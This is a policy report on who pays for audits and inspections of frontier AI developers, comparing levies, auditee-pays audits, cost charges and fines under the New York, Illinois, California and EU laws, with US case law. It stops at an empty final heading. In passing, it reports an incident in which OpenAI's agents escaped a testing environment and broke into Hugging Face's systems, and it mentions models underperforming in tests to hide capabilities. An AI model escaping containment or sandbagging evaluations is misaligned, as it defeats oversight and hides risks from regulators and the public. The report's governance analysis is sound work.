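# Charging AI developers for audits and inspections: who pays, what it deters, and what goes undetected

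## The ways to pay for auditing an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. For years these companies decided for themselves how to test their models for danger and how much of the results to publish. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York do not require this, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the three states. Such audits take expert staff and sometimes a great deal of computing power, and legislators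 have to decide who pays for them.

The Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use most of the same terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risks are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and manages these risks, so the developer writes much of the standard by which others will later judge it.

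An audit is an examination of a developer's practices or models against a stated standard, usually by an independent organisation. An inspection is an examination by a public authority using legal powers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) compares audits to the yearly audit of a company's accounts, and inspections to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on food and medicines. It treats a company's review of itself as a self-assessment.

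### What an audit examines and who carries it out

An auditor of an AI developer can interview staff and examine documents, internal controls (for instance, who must approve a release and whether they did) and the models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for all of this, plus records of training and of how the company allocates its computing power. The Illinois audit is narrower. Its auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail, but the list of required contents does not oblige the auditor to test a model. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

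An auditor who reads documents pays mainly for staff time, while one who tests a model also pays for computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) shows that an auditor's needs vary with the question. In its simulated audits, more data and computing power did most to improve estimates of whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer passing off one answer as another. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with costs rising as the auditor takes less on trust. They judge that the two highest levels, which would go furthest towards ruling out deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

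The investigations of a 2026 incident give some idea of what an audit might cost. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation, by the non-profit evaluator METR, took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices, and Goyal and colleagues note that it was confined to seven questions agreed beforehand. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's own analysis used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, depending on the chips, though the company may have diverted capacity it already had. The example below uses a hypothetical cost of $5 million for a thorough audit, which is plausible given these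 figures.

Few organisations can audit an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at a few hundred full-time people. They count roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist.

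California's law SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that a state agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers do not have to use an IVO.

### Four ways to pay

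Suppose eight large frontier developers operate in a state, and that an audit of one of them costs $5 million.

The state can pay for audits out of general taxation. Britain funds its AI Security Institute this way, at about £66 million a year. Taxpayers then pay the $5 million, and the developer pays nothing towards it even if the auditor finds a serious breach.

A government can fund audits through a levy, which every covered developer owes whether or not it has broken a rule. Both the RAISE Act and the Illinois act fund their regulators this way, in pro rata shares. If eight developers split a $5 million levy equally, each pays $625,000. If they split it by revenue, a developer with 40 per cent of the group's revenue pays $2 million.

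In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the whole $5 million. Illinois has adopted this model for its yearly audits but forbids payment that depends on the result. California sets the same condition for IVOs.

Finally, the state can impose a cost charge, which bills the developer for the audit only if the audit establishes a violation. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), already has such a charge. It bills a business for the hours HSE spends identifying a breach and helping to put it right. HSE (2026) gives the hourly rate as £188, so a 20-hour case would cost the business £3,760.

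| Way to pay | If the audit finds a breach | If it finds none | What the breach adds to the audited developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers pay $5m | Taxpayers pay $5m | Nothing |
| Levy in equal shares | All eight developers pay $625,000 each | All eight developers pay $625,000 each | Nothing |
| Auditee-pays | The audited developer pays $5m | The audited developer pays $5m | Nothing |
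| Cost charge | The audited developer pays $5m | Taxpayers or levy-payers pay $5m | $5m, or $4.375m if a levy covers audits that find nothing |

The cost charge is the only option that makes a developer's audit bill depend on how it behaved. Because only violators pay it, it is a poor sole source of funding. If the regulator audits all eight developers at $5 million each and finds two in breach, it recovers $10 million of the $40 million it spent. If a levy spread equally over all eight covers the other $30 million, the six compliant developers each pay $3.75 million and the two violators each pay $8.75 million. Without the cost charge, each developer would have paid $5 million.

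The method of payment also affects what auditors find. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, as they think happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Cooley advises its clients that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators, which gives developers good reason to prefer a lenient auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Illinois's ban on payment by results removes the crudest form of the problem, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. A cost charge can have the opposite effect, because a regulator that recovers its costs only when it finds a violation has a reason to find one, and some of its findings may then be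 false.

Besides these four methods, Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers and by businesses that build on the models. They don't recommend any method because there is so little evidence comparing them. Philanthropy and developers currently pay for most auditing.

### How a levy, a cost charge and a fine differ

A developer in breach may owe three kinds of payment, which are easy to confuse because the developer makes all of them.

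A levy funds the regulator's operations, and its size depends on the regulator's budget, which in Illinois includes any deficit from earlier years. A company owes the levy only because it is a large frontier developer, so it has little to dispute beyond whether the law covers it and whether the regulator has divided the total correctly.

A cost charge requires a company to pay for the investigation it made necessary. HSE's *Guidance on the application of Fee for Intervention (FFI)* (2022) describes the British scheme as shifting part of the cost of regulation in this way. Because the charge cannot exceed the cost of the investigation, a trivial breach that takes months to untangle brings a larger bill than a grave one that an inspector spots in an afternoon. Before it can send the bill, the regulator needs a finding of violation and records of what it spent, and the developer can contest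 either.

A fine punishes or deters, and its size should reflect how serious the breach is. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Attorney General has to sue to collect it. The $5 million cost charge in the example would be five times the maximum fine for a first violation. A charge that large may deter more than the fine does, although deterrence is not its official purpose, and a court might well ask whether it is in fact a penalty.

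There are practical reasons to combine a levy, a cost charge and a fine. Fines come in irregularly and may not reach the regulator (Illinois pays them into a fund of the Attorney General's), so a levy has to cover salaries and routine work. A levy alone makes careful developers pay for investigating careless ones, which a cost charge partly corrects. A fine is still useful because neither the levy nor the cost charge reflects how bad the violation was. The Illinois act has a levy, a fine and audits that developers pay for, but no cost charge.

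### Four types of violation

How often a violator receives a bill depends on what it did. The RAISE Act penalises four types of conduct, some much more visible to outsiders than others.

A missing filing is the easiest violation to spot. Anyone can check a developer's website to see whether it has published its framework and the required report for each model it releases, and New York will also publish a list of the developers that have filed their disclosure statements. But large developers must send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and only the regulator will know if one is missing.

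A developer's false statements are usually public, but the facts that contradict them are usually inside the company. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor cannot prove a violation just by proving that a claim was wrong.

Failure to follow the developer's own framework is similar. Anyone can read what the framework promises, except for passages the developer has lawfully redacted, but checking whether engineers ran the promised tests before a release requires internal records and interviews. Vague promises are even harder to check, and Brundage and colleagues find that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague.

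An unreported incident or a hidden capability may leave no public trace. A hidden capability is a dangerous ability missing from the developer's published assessments, either because the developer concealed it or because the model performed below its real ability when tested. New York has no separate offence for this. Depending on what the developer knew, it could count as a false statement, a breach of the framework, or no violation. Incident reports to the state are exempt from disclosure, so an outsider who sees no report cannot tell whether the developer failed to file one. Some alarming events also do not have to be reported. Goyal and colleagues observe that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers a narrow class of "critical safety incidents" defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

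### Why the chance of getting caught matters

A developer that skips a safety test saves time and money immediately, but it pays a charge only if the regulator audits it, the auditor finds the breach, and the finding is upheld when the developer challenges it. A large charge can therefore have little effect on the developer's decision. If one violator in ten pays a $5 million charge, a company that cares only about the average outcome will treat it as a cost of $500,000. Raising the charge and catching more violators both help, but a high charge for missing web pages does nothing about a capability that no auditor can find. A higher charge also gives the developer more reason to fight the finding.

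Whether cost charges suit AI developers depends on whether, and under what conditions, the law lets a regulator bill a violator for an investigation. It also depends on how much a charge deters in theory, in experiments and in the industries that already use one, and on which violations an AI audit can detect. Regulators would also need a fee schedule that still works when violations are hard to find and developers dispute the findings.

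## What AI laws and bills say about who pays

New York, Illinois and California can all fine a developer that breaks their AI safety laws, for example by ignoring its own frontier AI framework, but none of the three laws lets the state charge that developer for the cost of the investigation. New York and Illinois can recover at least part of the cost through a levy on all large frontier developers, while California has no levy, so its taxpayers pay.

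### The levies in New York and Illinois

New York added its levy late. Earlier versions of the bill did not have one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but legislators had dropped that requirement before the levy was added. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

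New York's regulator is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their owners and contacts and paid their share of the office's expenses. Those expenses include "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. For example, the salary of an official who reads incident reports would be a direct cost, and office rent an indirect one. The wording looks broad enough to cover the office's inquiries into a particular developer, in which case its competitors would help pay for them.

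The act does not define a pro rata share. The office could divide its costs equally, which would favour the biggest companies, or divide them by revenue or some measure of computing power. The general rule-making power in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment presumably lets it choose.

Each year, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security estimates what the act will cost to administer, divides the total among the large frontier developers, and adds any deficit from earlier years. An unexpected investigation can cause such a deficit, which all the developers then share. Suppose the agency budgets $4 million and eight developers pay $500,000 each. One of them breaks the law, and the agency spends an extra $2 million investigating. The following year it adds $250,000 to every developer's bill. The violator pays an eighth of the cost it caused, and seven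 companies that did nothing wrong pay the other $1.75 million. If the agency had instead charged the violator for the cost of the investigation, the violator would have paid the full $2 million.

The Illinois General Assembly made the fees non-refundable in most cases and did not require the agency to credit a surplus to the next year's bills. Developers must cover any shortfall but have no clear right to get a surplus back. They also start paying early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the disclosure rules begin in January 2027, a year before developers must have a framework or an audit.

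The New York and Illinois levies may not cover the most expensive cases. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the large fines, but the levy goes to another agency. New York's levy covers the Department of Financial Services' expenses. Illinois's covers "the cost of administration of this Act", which might include the Attorney General's work reviewing incident reports, but developers pay the agency, and the act has no rule for sharing the money with the Attorney General. Taxpayers will probably pay for much of the investigation and litigation in any serious case.

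### Penalties for failing to file or pay

The New York and Illinois acts let the regulator impose "civil penalties, fees, and costs" after a hearing if a developer operates without a current disclosure statement, puts false information in it or pays its levy late. But the acts list only two such charges, and neither is a separate charge for costs. The first is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file the statement or correct false information. The second is "an amount equal to the assessments owed".

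Neither item depends on what the regulator spent. If officials spent $300,000 discovering that a developer had concealed one of its owners, and the developer took 30 days to correct its statement, the penalty would be $30,000. The levy would cover the remaining $270,000.

The second item could mean either that the regulator may collect the unpaid levy or that it may impose a further sum of the same size as a punishment. A developer that owed $625,000 would pay $625,000 on the first reading and $1.25 million on the second. The difference matters because the $1,000 a day applies to missing and false filings, and neither act extends it to late payment. On the first reading, a developer loses nothing under this provision by waiting for the hearing before it pays.

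At $1,000 a day, a developer that never files pays $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. But the regulator can impose the daily penalty without going to court, which it cannot do with the larger fines.

### How the fines relate to the cost of an investigation

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, regardless of earlier violations (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law). New York's maximum rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each subsequent one (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, Public.Law, 2026). A developer that committed three violations would face at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The New York total assumes that the court would count the second and third violations as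 subsequent. It might not if the Attorney General brought all three in one lawsuit, because the act does not define "subsequent violation."

All three states tie the amount of the fine to the severity of the violation. An Attorney General who spent $2 million proving a minor breach could not use this wording to justify a bigger fine. The state therefore loses money on minor breaches that are hard to prove, and an office with a limited budget has reason not to pursue them. Charging the developer for the cost of the investigation would reduce that reluctance.

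New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Under the present law, the state pays for the time spent investigating such an argument, but a cost charge could make the developer pay for it if the argument failed.

The closest thing to cost recovery in Illinois is that fines go into the Attorney General's fund, where they might cover some of the cost of winning a case if the fund's rules allow it. But the fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, which would often be less than the case cost, and the amount isn't based on that cost.

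Unlike California and New York, Illinois also penalizes a developer that fails to have its yearly audit. The same maximum fines apply. At the hypothetical $5 million for a thorough audit, five years of audits would cost $25 million. The maximum fines for skipping all five would total $13 million, so a company that considered only these two figures would skip the audits.

The incentive to comply is probably stronger than that. The Illinois audit can consist largely of reading documents and interviewing staff, so it may cost far less than $5 million. A missing audit is also easy to notice, because the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and a company that openly ignored the law would invite other trouble. Still, the fine isn't tied to the money the developer saves by skipping the audit. The state could create that link by commissioning the missing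 audit itself and billing the developer, but the act doesn't give it that power.

### Who pays the auditor

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. Besides banning payment by results, the act prohibits the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. "Financial interest" presumably covers things such as shares and loans but not the hope of being rehired the next year, because counting that hope would prevent almost any commercial auditor from auditing the same developer twice.

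The ban on payment by results also limits how Illinois could introduce a cost charge. The act rules out the simplest version, in which the auditor bills the developer only when it finds a violation. The charge would have to be a separate debt to the state, covering the state's own work.

The state would have a lot of its own work to charge for. An auditor's report can describe material deviations from the law, but it does not make the developer liable for a fine. The Attorney General still has to prove the violation in court, and the developer may have removed trade secrets and security details from the copy of the report that the Attorney General receives. If the important evidence was redacted, the state has to find it again at public expense, even though the developer has already paid an auditor to look at it.

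California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for the independent verification organisations described earlier, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CIO Dive, expects the two laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

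Under AB 1405, auditors pay an annual registration fee, according to the official digest of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A state agency sets the fee and puts the proceeds into a fund for running the register. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Auditors will no doubt pass the fee on to the companies they audit, but every client will pay roughly the same whether or not it has broken a rule. The agency may also investigate auditors for misconduct, and can remove an offender from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. The digest does not mention any charge for the investigation.

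The register may have little effect on frontier developers for now. An earlier version of AB 1405, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered only audits that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. If the final law kept that definition, it would not cover an audit that a developer commissions voluntarily to check its compliance with SB 53.

Legislators also weakened a safeguard that matters when the audited company pays for the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors can now apply for a job with the developer as soon as their work on the audit ends, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever the rules on fees.

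### The ASSURE Act

California may soon stop AI developers from choosing their own examiners. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and rename it. As her office describes the bill in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. The bill would define these as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That definition would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its strictest duties.

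Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". He reports that it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure, and that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor. Bonta's support matters because only the Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53.

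Bauer-Kahan's office does not say in its summary who would pay the evaluators. Whoever pays, having the state assign evaluators would deal with the worst feature of the auditee-pays model, because an evaluator would not need the developer's approval to be hired again. It would not by itself make what a developer pays depend on its conduct. Legislators could do that by charging each developer for the extra hours evaluators spend investigating a confirmed breach, and using taxes or a levy to cover the routine work.

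### Federal proposals

Congress could override some of these arrangements. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had introduced it in Congress by early December 2026. If Congress passed this draft, it could suspend the levies in New York and Illinois and the duties they fund, although companies and states would probably go to court over which provisions counted as regulating development.

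Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines registration fees, audits that developers pay for, and fines for each day of a violation. It limits the registration fees to the cost of the registration scheme, so they could not pay for an investigation. A developer could limit the daily fines by fixing the problem quickly, whereas a cost charge depends on the length of the investigation, which the developer can shorten by cooperating.

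Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state act, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as the state's. A developer that did so would count as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it met the federal standard, and it might argue that it no longer owed the state levy. New York's equivalent rule covers only incident reporting, so a developer there would keep paying.

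### The European Union

The EU has a true cost charge, but it comes from a product safety law older than the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, the work national authorities do to find unsafe or unlawful products on sale. Its Article 15 allows each member state to authorise these authorities to recover the full cost of their activities, including testing, from the company responsible in cases of non-compliance. Article 74 of the AI Act applies the regulation to AI systems, so an authority with this power can bill the provider of an unlawful AI system.

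Suppose a national authority spends €200,000 testing software that ranks job applicants. If the software breaks the AI Act, the authority can charge the provider up to that amount on top of any fine. If the software complies, the public pays. However, Article 15 allows member states to create this charge but does not require them to, so a provider that sells the same unlawful system in two countries could be billed for testing in only one.

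The charge in Article 15 of the 2019 regulation does not clearly apply to the companies this subject mostly concerns, the providers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act treats these models separately from AI systems, and the European Commission supervises them. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the provider's documents do not settle whether it complies or when the Commission wants to investigate a risk on a European scale. The AI Act has no provision for charging the provider, so the cost falls on the EU budget. The omission could be deliberate. Article 94 gives these providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, but no similar provision extends Article 15 to them. The EU also already charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervisory fee.

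It is less clear whether a company can be charged for the supervision of a chatbot it builds on its own model. The chatbot is an AI system, but the AI Act has the Commission's AI Office supervise it, with the powers of a market surveillance authority. A developer would have a good argument against paying a bill from the AI Office, because Article 15 lets member states authorise their own authorities to recover costs, and the AI Office belongs to no member state.

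European fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, and a €5 million charge for an evaluation would add less than 1 per cent to that. In California the same charge would be several times the maximum fine for a violation. Charging developers for the cost of evaluations would make the most difference in the American states, which do not do so.

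Among enacted laws, only the EU's rules for AI systems contain a cost charge, and it applies only in member states that have chosen to adopt it. New York and Illinois have a levy. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have neither.

| Law | Who funds the regulator | Who pays the auditor | Maximum fine | Can the regulator bill a violator for the investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
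| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, through a levy | No audit required | $1m, then $3m per violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, through a levy that includes past deficits | The developer, whatever the result | $1m, then $3m per violation | No |
| California, SB 53 | Taxpayers | No audit required | $1m per violation | No |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors, through registration fees | Not specified | Removal from the register and referral to other authorities | No |
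| EU, AI systems | Mainly national taxpayers | The provider, where a system needs outside assessment before sale | €35m or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15m or 3% for most other breaches | Yes, if the member state allows it |
| EU, general-purpose models | The EU budget | The Commission, for its own evaluations | €15m or 3% of turnover | No |

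## When the law lets a regulator bill a violator

A legislature that wanted to add a cost charge to an AI safety law could copy many existing laws. California's licensing boards bill the professionals they discipline, and the EU and Britain have similar charges for food businesses and polluters. American courts have mostly accepted such charges, but with conditions. Some of those conditions would be awkward for an AI regulator, because its investigations may be expensive and developers can often dispute its findings in good faith.

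### Three existing cost charges

*Section 125.3* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) lets a board in the state's Department of Consumer Affairs ask for its costs when it disciplines a licence holder. These boards license nurses, builders, car repairers and many others. If the licensee is found to have broken the licensing law, the administrative law judge who hears the case may order the licensee to pay up to the reasonable cost of investigating and prosecuting it, including the state's legal fees up to the date of the hearing. The board can reduce or cancel the award but cannot raise it, and the licensee can challenge it in the state's trial court. *Special Fee Shifting Statute*, a post on a lawyers' blog, describes a case in which the Bureau of Automotive Repair won $35,366.40 after several undercover operations against a smog-check business.

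California can charge violators for the cost of an investigation even if, like AI developers, they hold no licence. Under Section 12015.5 of the California Business and Professions Code, anyone who breaks the state's weights and measures law owes the reasonable cost of the investigation once a court has convicted them or held them civilly liable. This is probably the closer model for AI, because California's Attorney General also has to go to court to prove a violation of SB 53.

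Article 79 of Regulation 2017/625, the EU's law on official checks of food and animal feed, sets a narrower condition for billing. If an authority finds a breach and then needs extra, unplanned checks to learn how far the problem extends or whether the business has fixed it, the authority must charge the business for those checks. The bill can cover staff, travel, equipment and laboratory tests, at actual cost or at a flat rate. The business can appeal the bill under national law and can pay for a second expert opinion on the samples.

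Suppose a routine inspection costing €2,000 finds contaminated salad, and the authority spends another €15,000 tracing the contamination. Article 79 makes the business pay the €15,000. The American fee for reinspecting food plants works similarly. In an AI version, the public would pay for the first audit and the developer would pay for the work that followed, such as checking whether a hidden capability in one model also existed in its successor. But the first discovery may well be the expensive part. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation suits AI better in this respect, since it also covers the testing that reveals the breach.

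Britain's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 lets ministers give regulators such as the Environment Agency the power to issue enforcement cost recovery notices. The regulator must first impose a formal sanction, such as a variable fine or an order to repair damage. To do that, it must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the business committed an offence, whereas HSE's Fee for Intervention requires only an inspector's opinion. The notice can cover the costs of investigation, administration and expert or legal advice up to the time of the sanction. The business can demand a breakdown and does not have to pay any cost it shows was unnecessary. It can also appeal to a tribunal against the decision to charge or the amount.

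The British standard of proof would be hard to meet in many AI cases. A regulator could prove that a developer failed to submit a filing, but perhaps not that it misread a vague promise in its own framework.

### The chiropractor's bill

The most useful American ruling on cost charges concerns Robert Zuckerman, a chiropractor. The State Board of Chiropractic Examiners accused him of sexual misconduct with two patients and incompetent treatment of a third. The board found the misconduct proved but apparently offered no evidence of incompetence. It suspended Zuckerman for 60 days, put him on probation for five years and ordered him to pay $17,500 in investigation and prosecution costs. Zuckerman argued that such charges violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because the fear of a bigger bill discourages chiropractors from asking for a hearing.

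In 1999 the California Supreme Court struck down a law that made teachers who unsuccessfully contested their dismissal pay half the cost of the hearing, including half of the adjudicator's pay. Despite that precedent, Justice Joyce Kennard (2002), writing for the same court in *Zuckerman v. State Bd. of Chiropractic Examiners*, upheld a charge on disciplined chiropractors. They paid for the investigation and prosecution but never for the adjudicator, and at least 30 other states had similar charges. The board had the legitimate aim of saving public money, while the court had concluded that the teachers' law was really meant to discourage hearings. The board could also reduce or waive its charge, but every teacher who lost had to pay.

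Kennard took Zuckerman's worry seriously but separated the costs by date. A chiropractor who admits everything still owes what the board spent before it filed formal charges, so only the costs after that point give anyone a reason to avoid a hearing. If an AI regulator spent $4 million before accusing a developer and $1 million afterwards, only the last $1 million would discourage the developer from contesting the accusation.

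The court told the board to use its discretion in a way that protects people with a reasonable defence. The board cannot charge the full cost if that would unfairly penalise a chiropractor who used the hearing to defeat some of the accusations or win a lighter sanction. It must consider whether the chiropractor honestly believed in the defence, whether the defence was arguable, and whether the chiropractor can pay. It also cannot charge the full cost of a disproportionately large investigation into "relatively innocuous misconduct". A trial judge can review the result and weigh the evidence independently. The board does not have to pay the legal costs of a chiropractor who wins.

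Ability to pay would rarely matter for a company with revenues above $500 million, but the other conditions could matter a great deal. If California spent $5 million on staff and computing and proved only that a developer had described one test inaccurately, it probably could not recover the whole sum. A developer accused of breaking its own framework will also often have an arguable defence, because it wrote the framework and can explain what it meant by the wording. The regulator would then have to consider a discount in the very cases that had cost the most to investigate.

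The judges disagreed about whether these conditions were wise. Justice Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the charge was lawful but called the new standards "subjective, amorphous, and miserably inexact" and predicted endless litigation over bills. She thought discouraging people from overusing public hearings was a good reason for a charge. Justice Kathryn Werdegar accepted the conditions only because the 1999 ruling compelled them. Brown's prediction seems more worrying for AI than for chiropractors. A chiropractor may not find it worth paying a lawyer to dispute $17,500, but a developer could spend several hundred thousand dollars disputing a $5 million bill and still save money if it won.

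Courts outside California do not have to follow *Zuckerman*, and they could reasonably require fewer safeguards when the charge falls on a large company, because a developer that receives a bill risks only money, while a chiropractor risks losing a profession. Still, some federal appeals courts, while upholding the laws before them, have worried about laws that would make convicted defendants pay prosecution costs in every case. A cost charge that the regulator can reduce is therefore legally safer than an automatic one.

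### Fees and taxes

An American agency also needs a statute that clearly lets it collect the money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once charged cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover what it spent regulating them, relying on a 1952 act that let federal agencies charge for their services. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read that act narrowly. It reasoned that a fee pays for a benefit to the payer that the rest of society does not share, such as a licence, while a charge for regulation that protects the public is more like a tax. The Court was unwilling to assume that Congress had given an agency the power to tax.

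A developer under investigation has not asked to be investigated and gets nothing of value from it, so a federal AI regulator could not safely bill violators under a general power to charge fees.

In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld charges that made pipeline companies fund their own safety regulation. It held that Congress may let an agency recover costs from companies that do not directly benefit, whether the charge is a fee or a tax, if Congress makes that intention clear and gives the agency adequate guidance.

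Since voters passed Proposition 26 in 2010, California's constitution has treated most compulsory payments to the state as taxes, and a bill that raises a tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The constitution makes exceptions for the reasonable cost of investigations, inspections and audits, and for charges that the state imposes because someone broke the law. A cost charge on violators may be easier to defend than a levy on all developers, because it seems to fit both exceptions. The levy fits only the first, and a developer could argue that its share was unreasonably large.

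### Whether a developer can demand a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had been fining people for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the type of remedy mattered most. Civil penalties punish wrongdoers and do not simply restore what someone has lost, and courts historically tried such cases before juries. Securities fraud also closely resembles ordinary fraud, which confirmed the conclusion.

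Telephone companies then cited *Jarkesy* to challenge fines the FCC had imposed in 2024 for how they handled customers' location data. The fines were about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The companies paid and appealed. One federal appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the other companies' fines.

The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in June 2026, by eight votes to one, but its reasoning left the agency with less power than it had seemed to have. The Court held that FCC fines are not binding. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue it, and a jury decides the facts afresh. Until then, the company owes no interest and faces no penalty for withholding payment, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid fine against it. AT&T and Verizon had together paid about $104 million that they could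 have kept until a jury ruled. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the Court declined to address the companies' argument for a refund. Justice Clarence Thomas, the sole dissenter, would have returned the money because the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

Neither ruling settles whether an agency can impose a cost charge without a jury. The agency could argue that the charge is not a punishment because it only reimburses the public for what the agency spent, and that the Court has long let officials collect public revenue without juries. A developer would answer that the charge applies only after proof of wrongdoing, and that juries traditionally heard suits to collect a debt. The Court has also warned against expanding the exceptions to the jury right. A federal agency that imposed a binding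 $5 million charge in its own hearing would be taking a serious legal risk.

The risk probably varies with the violation. A false statement about catastrophic risk resembles common-law fraud, as the claims in *Jarkesy* did. A missing disclosure form has no obvious equivalent in the common law, so the agency would have a better case for deciding the matter itself. But missing forms cost almost nothing to investigate, so the large bills would come from the fraud-like cases, where the developer has the strongest claim to a jury.

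Congress could follow the FCC model and make the bill a demand that becomes binding only after a trial. The agency would then have to give up some useful ways of collecting the money. California's chiropractic board, for instance, generally may not renew the licence of someone who has not paid its costs. If a federal law similarly barred a developer from releasing models until it paid, the demand would be binding before any trial, and the law would no longer follow the FCC model.

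The FCC model also depends on the Justice Department, which might decide that a case is too weak or too small to pursue. A developer that expected this would wait instead of paying. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits. It also sees some support in the ruling for letting companies choose between an agency hearing and a federal court.

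The Seventh Amendment does not apply to state courts, so it does not directly limit a cost charge in California, New York or Illinois. But state constitutions have their own jury guarantees, which may raise similar arguments. All three states could avoid most of the problem by having the court that imposes a fine add the investigation costs to the same judgment. That would be slower than having the agency bill the developer, but the Attorney General has to sue for the large fines anyway.

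### The fishing monitors

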